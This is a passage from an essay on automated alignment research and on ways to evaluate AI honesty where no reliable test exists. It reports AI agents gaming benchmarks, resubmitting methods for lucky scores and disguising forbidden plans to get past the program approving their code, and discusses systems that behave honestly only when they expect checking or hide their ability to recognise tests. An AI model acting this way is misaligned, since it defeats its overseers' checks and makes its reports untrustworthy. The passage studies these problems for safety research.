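The second experiment, from August 2026, was much broader. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each had between three and five benchmarks. The main measure was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

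share achieved = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raises a model's honesty score from 0.50 to 0.91, it achieves 82% of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods achieved from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

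For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, in about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which will have been high by luck.

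A benchmark can also be too coarse to detect a problem, as X-rays were for the pyrochlores. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the test for following instructions could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though scores on this test fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

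Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved their code. The researchers reported none of these attempts as winning methods.

Both teams deliberately chose tasks that could be scored. Anthropic wanted a problem with a "single, objective measure of success" and said that most alignment problems aren't like this. Chen and colleagues cited Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason to prefer tasks where a benchmark determines whether a method works. Both teams' results are good evidence that AI agents can speed up measurable safety research, but they don't contradict the pessimistic argument, which concerns tasks without a reliable measure.

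Anthropic hopes that progress on measurable problems will lead to progress on less measurable ones. If agents find better ways for weak supervisors to train strong models, developers could use those methods to train AI systems to judge less measurable work. Somebody would still have to check whether those systems judged it well.

### Four substitutes for a test

Researchers have proposed several ways to work without a test that can settle the matter. The strengths and weaknesses of these proposals are easiest to see on a single claim, such as "An AI system that passes today's honesty tests will also report honestly on safety research that nobody can check." No one can test this claim directly, because it is about reports that nobody can check.

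One substitute is to score the system's predictions once the outcomes are known. Developers could ask it whether each of a long series of planned experiments will work, then compare its answers with the results. A wrong prediction isn't necessarily a lie, but a series of errors that all made the system look safer would be suspicious. Carlsmith suggests a faster version that uses past events the system hasn't learned about. For instance, researchers could give the A-Lab paper to a model whose training data predates it and ask whether the compounds were new.

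This takes many predictions. If a system misleads people once in every 1,000 answers, developers would have to score about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one misleading answer. Scoring also covers only questions that eventually get an answer. A system that was honest whenever it expected someone to find out, and dishonest otherwise, would have a perfect record.

Developers could also check whether the system's answers are consistent. Suppose it gives the claim about honesty a 90% chance of being true. In separate conversations, it puts the chance that such a system can recognise a test at 80%, and the chance that a system with this ability would be dishonest in its unchecked reports at 30%. The last two answers imply at least a 24% chance that the claim is false (0.8 × 0.3), but the first implies only 10%, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong.

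When answers contradict each other, a consistency check doesn't reveal which one is wrong, and the system could remove the contradiction by changing any of them. Consistent answers can also all be wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and coherent, and the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing such a story. A superintelligent suspect could easily invent one. Consistency checks are useful for finding careless mistakes, but they become weaker evidence of honesty as systems become more capable.

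A third approach is to break the claim into parts that are easier to check. The claim about honesty might become three smaller ones:

1. The tests detect dishonesty, and not just ignorance.
2. The system can't tell a test from real use.
3. Honesty on questions that people can check carries over to questions that they can't.

Researchers can examine the first part of the claim by training a model to lie about certain subjects and seeing whether the tests catch the lies. For the second, they can ask the system to sort records of tests from records of real use, though it might hide its ability to tell them apart. But the third part repeats most of the original claim, so breaking up the claim shows where the difficulty lies without removing it.

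The answers to the parts also have to be combined. If each of three answers is 90% likely to be true, the probability that all three are true is 73% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 70% to 90% depending on how they are related. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to deal with these dependencies. It still says that breaking up a question is worthwhile whenever people can judge the parts more accurately than the whole.

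The remaining substitute is to train a system on tasks that people can check and hope that its skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues consider a system that must design an experiment to test whether another model is honest. Since nobody can reliably grade the design, developers might train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem closely related, but a system that predicts well might have learned only how models behave on those tests, not what makes them lie. If the tests measure honesty poorly, even perfect predictions wouldn't help it design the experiment.

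Researchers can at least measure how well skills carry over between tasks they can grade. Carlsmith suggests training a system on the easiest level of physics problems, testing it on the next level, and using the result as evidence about a third level that nobody can grade. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's best method carried over well to mathematics, less well to coding, and not measurably to a production model. A-Lab's refinement program had learned from patterns of a single compound, and the critics objected, among other things, to its performance on dozens of other structures.

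A sandwiching experiment would be a closer test of the claim about honesty. The supervisors would train the system to be honest on easy questions, then ask it hard ones from a field they don't know, such as unpublished results in string theory, and specialists would grade its answers. If the system misled the supervisors, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If it was honest, that would be real evidence for the claim, unless the system had inferred that a specialist would read its answers.
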